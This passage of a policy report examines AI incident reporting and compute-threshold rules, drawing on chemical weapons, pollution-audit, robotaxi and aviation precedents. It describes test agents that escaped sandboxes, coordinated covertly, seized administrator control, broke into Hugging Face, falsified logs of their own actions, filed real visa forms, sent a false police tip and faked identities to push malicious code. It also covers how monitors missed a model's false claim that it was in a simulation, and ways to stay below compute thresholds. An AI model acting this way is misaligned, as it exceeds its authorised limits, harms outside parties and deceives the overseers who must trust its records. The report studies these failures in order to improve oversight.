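Syria, by contrast, deliberately left parts of its chemical weapons programme out of the declaration it made after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found gaps and inconsistencies, and over the next decade Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and work on six chemical warfare agents. It also held up consultations for more than two years, largely by refusing a visa to the OPCW team's lead technical expert. The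 OPCW knew for years that the declaration was incomplete but could not make Syria complete it, and 19 of the 26 issues it had raised were still unresolved when the government fell in December 2024.

### Auditors whom the factory did not choose

A government that cannot measure everything itself can require companies to hire an auditor. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required this of polluting factories since 1996. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The factory could choose a different auditor the next time.

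In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these terms for about half of 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned auditors to the factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

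Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors made up passing readings without taking measurements. Auditors working under the new terms were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also polluted about 0.2 standard deviations less, and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

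The result did not depend on finding better auditors, because it held when Duflo and colleagues compared reports by the same auditors under the two sets of terms. We can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed, because the factories got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. A government that adopted only random assignment, the cheapest part, could not count on the same improvement. An auditor who was paid a fixed fee and did not expect anyone to repeat the measurements might not visit the factory at all.

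Factories cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on a bad report. Even accurate audits would have given them little reason to change if the regulator had ignored the results.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres).

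A standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, required operators to report such a crash within a day and to send an update after ten days. Cruise filed both reports on time, but neither mentioned the dragging. Each report described a real collision, so a clerk checking for missing forms or contradictions would have found nothing wrong.

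Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Staff planned to show the officials a video rather than describe what the car had done. They had trouble with the internet connection while playing it, and still did not explain aloud what had happened. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found no deliberate attempt to deceive them. But in 2024, in an agreement with federal prosecutors to avoid trial, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

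The facts came out because the car had recorded them and more than one agency was asking about the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it first saw ended when the car stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the department the whole video. The department obtained the full recording and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, about three weeks after the crash.

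Cruise paid about $2.1 million in total: $1.5 million to NHTSA, a criminal fine of $500,000 and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. That was trivial for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm. It stopped its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. The crash report was therefore not the only cause, but Cruise never recovered its position after the suspension.

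This case offers limited reassurance. The crash happened on a public street, with an injured woman, emergency crews and a video, so officials knew from the start that there had been an accident and needed to learn only the rest of what happened. An AI incident confined to a company's own computers would have no outside witnesses.

### Confidential reports from pilots

Pilots in the United States have been reporting their own mistakes for fifty years, under a system that reduces their punishment if they do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, set up such a programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, and in 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA.

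*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares incident reporting across nine American industries and calls NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System the gold standard for a voluntary system. NASA does not regulate airlines, so it cannot impose penalties, and it can promise reporters anonymity. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database. The system has received more than two million reports.

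The FAA still gives pilots an incentive to report. A pilart who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days will normally escape a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. The offer does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with a recent violation on their record, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The protection therefore applies mostly to near misses and minor breaches, which leave no wreckage and which investigators would otherwise never hear about.

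NASA warns against using the number of reports to measure how often something happens. The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report, and a voluntary system reveals neither. Two hundred reports could mean 250 events of which pilots reported 80 percent, or 2,000 of which they reported 10 percent. If the total doubles the following year, flying may have become more dangerous, or an airline may have told its crews to file more often. The reports do establish a minimum, because if they describe two hundred different events, at least two hundred took place.

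The protection given to pilots who file reports skews the sample. A pilot has more to gain from filing when a controller has probably seen the mistake on radar than when nobody else could know about it. The database is therefore likely to contain a larger share of the visible errors than of the hidden ones. This does little harm if the aim is to learn how a confusing runway sign misleads people, because a few clear accounts may be enough. But it would be a serious flaw if a foreign government wanted to know whether errors were becoming more common.

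Aviation has some good incident counts, but they come from combining sources. Wei and Heim (2025), in a fuller version of the same paper, cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA. Most reports arrive through one system, and at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent that someone else had already submitted. Bird strikes also tend to leave marks on the aircraft, which mechanics can find whether or not the pilot reported the strike.

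Wei and Heim doubt that one system can serve both learning and punishment. People will not volunteer their errors to an agency that may fine them, but an agency that never fines anyone cannot hold a company to account. They propose building separate systems, as aviation has done.

### Which of these conditions AI data could meet

AI has no close equivalent to the air sampling that exposed the CFC-11 producers. That gas stays in the air for years, and scientists can detect it an ocean away from where it was released. A training run uses electricity and gives off heat while it lasts, but afterwards there may be nothing to find outside the data centre. At best, satellite images and power data would show investigators where to look for large data centres, roughly as measurements from the Gosan and Hateruma stations did for the foam factories. They would be of little use for monitoring incidents.

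A second party is easier to arrange, at least for developers that rent their chips. The developer and the cloud provider both have records of the same rental, as importers and exporters do of the same cargo, and experience with the treaty suggests how to avoid a 70 percent failure rate. A rule that asked both for an annual total in FLOP would repeat most of the OPCW's problems. A run that lasted from November to February would be split between two years, and the parties would make different assumptions about utilisation. It would be better for both to declare each large run separately before it starts, in hours on a named type of chip. The advance notification that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes comes close to this and resembles Schedule 1 more than Schedules 2 and 3.

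When a developer owns its chips, there is no cloud provider to contradict its reports. But the developer may have bought the chips from another company, so an authority could at least check how many it has by comparing the manufacturer's deliveries with the developer's inventory. Financial regulators face a similar problem, and supervisors of the largest multinational banks pool their data partly to see both sides of a transaction.

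In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considers how an international body might combine such sources. The IAEA compares what states declare with what its own inspectors find and with open sources such as trade news and scientific papers. Krawec rates 24 IAEA tools for use on AI. An inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states must file, gets a low rating for now because no body has the power to demand one. A shared database of public information gets a high rating because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. These ratings are probably right about what could happen soon, but the database would consist largely of company announcements, news reports and leaks, so much of it would not be independent of the companies.

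Governments could copy the Gujarat reform without any new technology. A levy on frontier developers could pay for the audits, and a national authority could assign the auditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a partial version, in which the developer chooses some verifiers and the government chooses others. Random assignment is less effective when only three or four firms can do the work and all of them hope for other business from the same few developers. But having few developers also helps, because an authority with ten or twenty declarations a year could re-check every one.

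Audits of AI training are harder to re-check than the pollution audits in Gujarat. There, an engineer could return to a working chimney and take another sample. A training run is over by the time the auditor arrives, so a second auditor would be reading the same company-written logs as the first. The law would have to require developers to preserve those logs in a form they could not alter without leaving a trace. Re-running a small part of the training would be a stronger test, but the auditor would need some chips and access to the model and data.

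Protecting those who report near misses could work if governments are clear about whom they are protecting. NASA's system mostly protects individuals. A pilot who files a report risks little, gains some immunity and does not need the airline's approval. A comparable system for AI would let an engineer describe a near miss to a body with no power to punish the company. Most safe harbour proposals instead protect the company, which has to consider legal risk, competitors and shareholders before it reports anything. Aviation also excludes accidents from this protection, and governments that did the same for AI would still need a legal duty to report serious harm.

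Even with a generous safe harbour, an authority would need several overlapping channels to produce statistics. If developers reported 60 incidents and the businesses using their models reported 40, with 24 appearing in both sets, a standard estimate of the total would be 60 × 40 / 24, or 100. The method assumes that being in one set does not affect an incident's chance of being in the other. In practice both groups would tend to notice the same conspicuous failures, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also depends on someone at each company recognising incidents, and pilots have had much longer than AI engineers to learn what a near miss looks like.

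## Whether AI companies notice and report their own incidents

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of incidents involving their own models. In most of these incidents, an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) acted on a real website or computer system while its developer was testing it. These accounts contain dates, unlike the companies' answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire, so outsiders can see how long each company took to notice each incident.

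### What a company gains and loses by reporting

Reporting an incident can delay a company's next model. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, and of models derived from it. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that OpenAI had also held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already cut off live web access for its internal evaluations when it disclosed a series of incidents in October. A company could make such changes without telling anyone, but after publicly admitting a problem, it will find it harder to resume work before outsiders are satisfied.

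A full report may also help competitors. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI let outside researchers publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from its models' reasoning and removed some details of how it had trained the main model, citing intellectual property in both cases.

Investors and lawyers read these reports too. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in late October, less than three weeks after disclosing that its models had misused government websites. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report may explain what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know.

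But companies also have reasons to report their incidents. A company that admits its failures is easier to believe when it says a problem is fixed, and it may earn leniency where the law offers a safe harbour. It may also want rules that bind its rivals. In a September assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic argued for a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier development. Each serious incident Anthropic reports strengthens the case for rules that would slow its competitors as well.

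A company that considered only its own interests would report an incident if

cost of reporting < chance that someone else reveals it × extra cost of having stayed silent

If reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million, and exposure after staying silent would cost an extra $100 million, the company would report only if it thought the chance of exposure was above 20 percent. Real companies cannot put figures on these costs and chances, and some of their staff would want to tell the truth anyway. But the calculation shows why outside observers can influence a company even if they find few incidents. The calculation applies only to incidents that the company knows about.

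### Concealment, narrow reading and ignorance

A company can under-report incidents through concealment, a narrow reading of the rules, or ignorance. In concealment, someone recognises an event as reportable but leaves it out or misdescribes it. In a narrow reading, staff know what happened but decide that the rule does not cover it. Ignorance includes cases where engineers saw something odd but nobody responsible for reporting learned of it or understood it.

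Each cause of unreported incidents needs a different remedy. Penalties can deter concealment, and a clearer definition of a reportable incident leaves companies less room to interpret it narrowly. A company that has not noticed an incident needs better monitoring, and a larger fine will help only if it persuades the company to pay for that monitoring.

Companies have had plenty of room to interpret "AI incident" narrowly. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of the term as of July 2025. In October 2026, three US federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident". Hoefer describes this as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and compromises the measures its operator uses to limit its task or keep humans in control. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The definition is broad, but the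 company still has to decide which actions are significant.

### How OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity exercises in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

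| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were misusing an internal system; on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of that system, and took it offline |
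| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face |
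| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

OpenAI's monitoring had produced warnings well before the breach, and staff had investigated them. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting in May and the discovery on 20 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages in early July, and that in hindsight some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. On this account, ignorance caused the delay, even though the staff who investigated the June alert had already found that agents were using an internal system as a message board.

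Even the alert on 19 July came from activity after the breach, directed at OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating that activity, OpenAI staff found access credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation, in which it also found the address of an OpenAI server.

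Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events and knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not who was running the agent, while OpenAI knew whose agents they were but not where they had been. The companies identified the incident by comparing their records, much as the OPCW tries to do with records from importers and exporters. This took them a day because they were comparing the same few files, whereas the OPCW has to compare annual totals.

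OpenAI went public one day after making the connection. By then, Hugging Face had the server's address and had already reported the breach to law enforcement. OpenAI had little reason to expect its part to stay secret, so its promptness is weak evidence of how it would handle an incident that no victim could trace.

OpenAI's full technical report followed on 26 August. Forlini (2026) observed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the instructions researchers had given the agents. It also contained none of the code or system evidence that Hugging Face had included in its own report four weeks earlier.

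### What Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start checking its own tests on 23 July, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). A week later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured. The earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

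The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did and the reasoning it wrote down. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic's staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

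Anthropic's July disclosure was therefore incomplete, though apparently not on purpose. Its explanation also changed. In July it said that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that the models had seemed to think they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly. An authority that required only one early report would have been left with the wrong number of incidents and a misleading account of their cause.

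Better monitoring should shorten these delays. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that can block an agent while it is working reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But other monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because they treated as true the model's written claim that it was in a simulation.

Casar doubted that Anthropic would have found the incidents without OpenAI's example. He also complained that the company had not said how many times in the past year a model used internally had acted outside its authorised limits. An international monitoring system would need that kind of figure for every developer.

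In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases, in which models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions on access to data. In one case, Hoefer writes, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real visa application form on a State Department website and submitted that instead.

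The model filed one application with the State Department in May and 19 in August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic told the department about them on 8 October, a day before it published its report (Aydogan 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). By then, more than four months had passed since the first application and between five and ten weeks since the rest. Anthropic had publicly disclosed its first three incidents and begun searching for more before the model filed the August applications, though it had started that search with cybersecurity exercises.

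In July, another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic noticed it in late September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. Most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the tip. If a law had required Anthropic to report within a day of discovering it, the police would have found out perhaps one or two weeks earlier.

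Anthropic judged that the October cases had minimal real-world effects. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their own request, but it notified the affected agencies and briefed the White House, which responded by calling such reports mandatory. None of the accounts suggests that the State Department or the police were about to trace the forms to Anthropic, so the company seems to have reported events that it could have kept quiet, which counts in its favour. But the events were minor, and so easier to disclose than an incident that had caused a death or exposed a valuable secret.

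A safeguard can also fail without any visible sign. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its filters for preventing help with biological weapons on 133 million contractor conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A filter that is not running raises no alerts, so staff who judged the system by its alerts would have seen nothing wrong for eleven months.

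### Who else can see an incident

Victims are the most obvious outside check, but they often miss what has happened. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the incidents it disclosed in July, and that neither had detected the activity. Even Hugging Face, a technology company with AI tools for detecting intrusions, could not identify the model, and a police department reading tips from the public has much less information to work with.

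Companies that build or run tests for developers sometimes see more than the developers do. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI, found another case in which OpenAI's models had broken into a real website. The site shared its name with a fictional company in the exercise, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). But such firms depend on developers for business, and they may have made the mistake that caused the incident.

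Government evaluators have their own access to the models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to win approval for it, but the project's human maintainer refused.

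AISI's test shows that a careful evaluator can be slow to notice this behaviour. It began on 25 July, and the institute discovered it on 28 July through general security monitoring, because it had no system for watching the exercise as it ran. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. It has since scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The results do not show how often the models behave this way in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters.

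An evaluator like AISI can find that a model is prone to a certain behaviour, and an authority can then ask the developer whether it has seen the same thing. But AISI sees only what happens in its own tests, so it could not have seen the visa applications.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps a public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It contains 44 cases so far, 25 of which involved some deception as well as overreach. The total is a minimum because METR can list only incidents that somebody has documented. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also worked inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from agents used there. Anthropic's January incident had already happened by then, but the company did not find it until August, so it could not have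 told METR about it.

Rival developers might also warn one another about incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to frontier models and dangerous capabilities. Its members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but as of November 2025 it was unclear how they used it in practice. An incident such as an agent filing a visa application by mistake would not clearly fall into any of these categories.

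### What the outside review of OpenAI could examine

OpenAI invited METR to study the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period for them to examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later.

Those dates excluded the warning in May and OpenAI's discovery of the breach on 19 and 20 July. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell within the period, but OpenAI and METR had agreed that the review would not cover the company's safeguards, its investigation or its planned remedies. The reviewers could describe in detail what the agents did, including how about 700 of them joined the attack, but they did not assess whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner, so outsiders still have to rely on OpenAI's own account of that.

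Within these limits, METR had a good way to check for missing data. OpenAI first gave it about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a larger one, bringing the total to around 1,300. METR then took a random sample of 100 messages between agents and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its files accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

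Agents had also falsified the record of at least one of their own actions in more than 7 percent of the transcripts. These falsifications were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no successful attempt to rewrite the logs on a larger scale, but it could not rule one out. Nuclear inspectors have to consider that an operator may tamper with a camera, but investigators of AI incidents must also consider that the system under investigation may tamper with the evidence without its operator's knowledge.

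METR had too much text to review unaided, so it delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught this model making several mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. The reviewers could not run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the report indicated otherwise. It also acknowledged that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this concern influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its findings. An unpaid reviewer who works by invitation has a milder version of the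 problem that the auditors in Gujarat had, since they wanted factories to hire them again.

METR has since said that a proper investigation needs to include running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has agreed to give METR broader access for a review of its four incidents. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, lets employees share confidential information and runs for an initial eight weeks.

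### GovAI's proposals

In September 2026 Zaheed Kara of GovAI, a research organisation, asked why existing reporting laws had revealed so little. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers' own announcements and companies that AI agents had breached. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn.

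Kara recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would make it harder for companies to interpret the rules narrowly, and it would cover the 2026 breaches disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic, which all took place during testing. It might also have brought the Hugging Face case to a regulator's attention earlier. On 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had seized control of an internal system. If it had reported this at once, officials could have asked whether it was safe to restart the evaluations two days later. But they would have had only six days before the breach began, so a report due at the end of the month would have come too late to help prevent it.

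A wider duty would also require rules for counting incidents. AISI's exercise produced 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs, which the institute treated as a single incident. Anthropic counted four attacks by the same model on the same target as one incident. Another developer might count every run separately and appear far more dangerous. An international body could not compare developers, or tell whether incidents were becoming more common, until all developers counted them the same way.

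Kara also wants governments to specify which data developers must preserve and to require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its source. METR's experience supports the first proposal, because many of its transcripts had gaps and OpenAI could not readily supply the times of individual actions. With better tracing, Hugging Face might have learned within hours whom to call.

Kara recommends compulsory independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. An investigator with legal authority would not need to worry about being invited back and could examine the company's own response, which METR could not. The brief also proposes trials of safe harbours to encourage early reporting, and follow-up checks that developers fix what went wrong and share the lessons.

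Most of these measures work only after somebody has noticed an incident. A duty to report near misses would not have revealed the false police tip in August, because nobody at Anthropic yet knew about it. Preserved records allow a later search, but outsiders could not check that search by sampling, the method Duflo and colleagues used on factory chimneys. More than half of those factories broke the pollution limit, so even a small sample was bound to include offenders. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs among some 481 million transcripts. An auditor who read a million transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 1.4 percent chance of finding any of those runs. A more practical test would be to plant records of staged incidents in the logs and count how many the company's search finds.

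## How developers can stay below a compute threshold

A company is unlikely to overlook a training run that occupies thousands of chips, although it can overlook an incident for months. If it under-reports compute, it is more likely to have counted selectively or built the model in a way that keeps the total below the legal threshold, neither of which requires it to report a false number.

### Why laws use training compute

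Lawmakers want extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents, to apply to the most capable models. Because a model's capabilities can't be tested before it is trained, they usually use training compute as a substitute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives several reasons for this choice. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Developers can estimate the total before training starts, and outsiders can in principle check it without seeing how the model works. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply.

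The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that it will. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Two models trained with 9.9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would probably have very similar capabilities, but in the EU only the second would require notification. Its developer could avoid having to notify the Commission by using about a tenth less training compute.

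Developers also count the compute they use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing threshold rules rely on figures reported by companies, and that no jurisdiction it examined had an independent technical way to verify them.

### What counts towards the total

Developers build a modern model in stages. Pretraining on a very large dataset gives the model most of its general abilities. Fine-tuning then adjusts it using a smaller, more specialised dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Developers also use existing models to write training material, known as synthetic data.

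The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. Under the much shorter rule in California's SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

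| Use of compute | EU guidelines (10^25 FLOP) | California (10^26 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, including rejected samples, unless the data are public | No explicit rule |
| Failed experiments and discarded runs | Exempt if they helped only by teaching the staff something | No explicit rule |
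| Training a larger model from which this one learns | Exempt | No explicit rule |
| Training separate models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Counts | No explicit rule |
| Safety tests that do not improve the model | Exempt | No explicit rule |

Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^24 for generating training data. No single part reaches the 10^25 threshold, but the sum is 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer has to notify the Commission. If it publishes the generated data, however, it can apparently leave out the compute used to make them, which lowers the total for the same model to 9 × 10^24.

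The Commission exempts public synthetic data because they may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. This is a good reason to exempt data made by others, but a developer can recognise its own. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would exempt only open resources that existed before the project began. They suggest that regulators might still count resources the developer itself had released in the previous six months or so.

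A Californian developer working at ten times this scale would use 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and another 2 × 10^25 for generating data. It would exceed the state's threshold only if generating data counts as part of the "original training run", and SB 53 does not specify whether it does.

A compute count that excludes data generation can miss most of the compute used. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on that move, so less than 0.2 percent of the compute went to updating the model. They would count self-play like this because the data are useful mainly to the model that produced them, but they would exclude synthetic data that could train any model, partly because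 such data are hard to trace. One public dataset, for example, contains answers from 17 models, many of them from companies that do not disclose their compute.

Researchers also disagree about whether developers should count discarded runs toward the threshold. Erben and colleagues agree with the Commission that developers should leave them out, since failed experiments add more to general knowledge than to any one model. Casper and colleagues object that developers could use this exclusion to hide a substantial part of a project. The exclusion is reasonable if an authority wants to predict how capable one model will be. But verifiers trying to account for every chip-hour in a data centre also need to know about discarded runs, because otherwise they cannot tell a failed experiment from a secret training run.

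Even when the rules are clear, the EU lets developers choose how to estimate their compute, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer whose true total was 1.1 × 10^25 could in good faith estimate 8.5 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold, and not notify anyone. Developers can base the estimate on chip records or on the size of the model and its training data. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of such estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If chip records gave 1.2 × 10^25 and the other method gave 8.6 × 10^24, a developer could use the lower figure and would not have to notify. Erben and colleagues would require both figures and use their geometric mean, which in this example is 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

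### Four ways to need less training compute

A developer can also change how it builds the model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) analyses four techniques that improve a model with less training compute than a new model of the same quality would need.

**Fine-tuning.** A developer could train a model using compute just below the threshold and then improve it through several rounds of fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos were mainly concerned about a US executive order, since revoked, that did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. The EU and California both count it. Pistillo and Villalobos would count it only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, to spare the many small developers who make minor adjustments to existing models. They chose that figure because published scaling data suggest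 that about 14.4 percent more compute produces the smallest statistically detectable improvement.

Their exemption would create a small loophole of its own. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and add 14 percent, reaching 1.03 × 10^25 without having to count the addition. Fine-tuning also now takes a larger share of training compute. It typically used less than 1 percent of a model's pretraining compute, but Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on training after pretraining. The simpler rule of counting all the compute the original developer uses on a model is therefore safer.

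Developers can use less compute by reusing existing models. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar techniques can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, but they caution that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure this. They also describe an "incognito" version, in which a developer trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it and sells only the student.

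Suppose training a teacher model takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP, using it to generate training data takes 10^24, and training a student model on that data takes 5 × 10^24. The EU's rules count the compute used to generate the data but not to train the teacher, so the student's total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines would have included the teacher's training. They point to a similar omission in the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, which left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model from which V3 partly learned.

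Another passage in the final guidelines might still put the student over the threshold. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after a large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation as one technique that makes models hard to tell apart. On that reading, the student is a later version of the teacher, which had already passed the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) takes a similar view of a lower threshold in the guidelines, counting the original model's compute when classifying a distilled one. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. Until it does, a developer can reasonably argue that the teacher's compute should not count.

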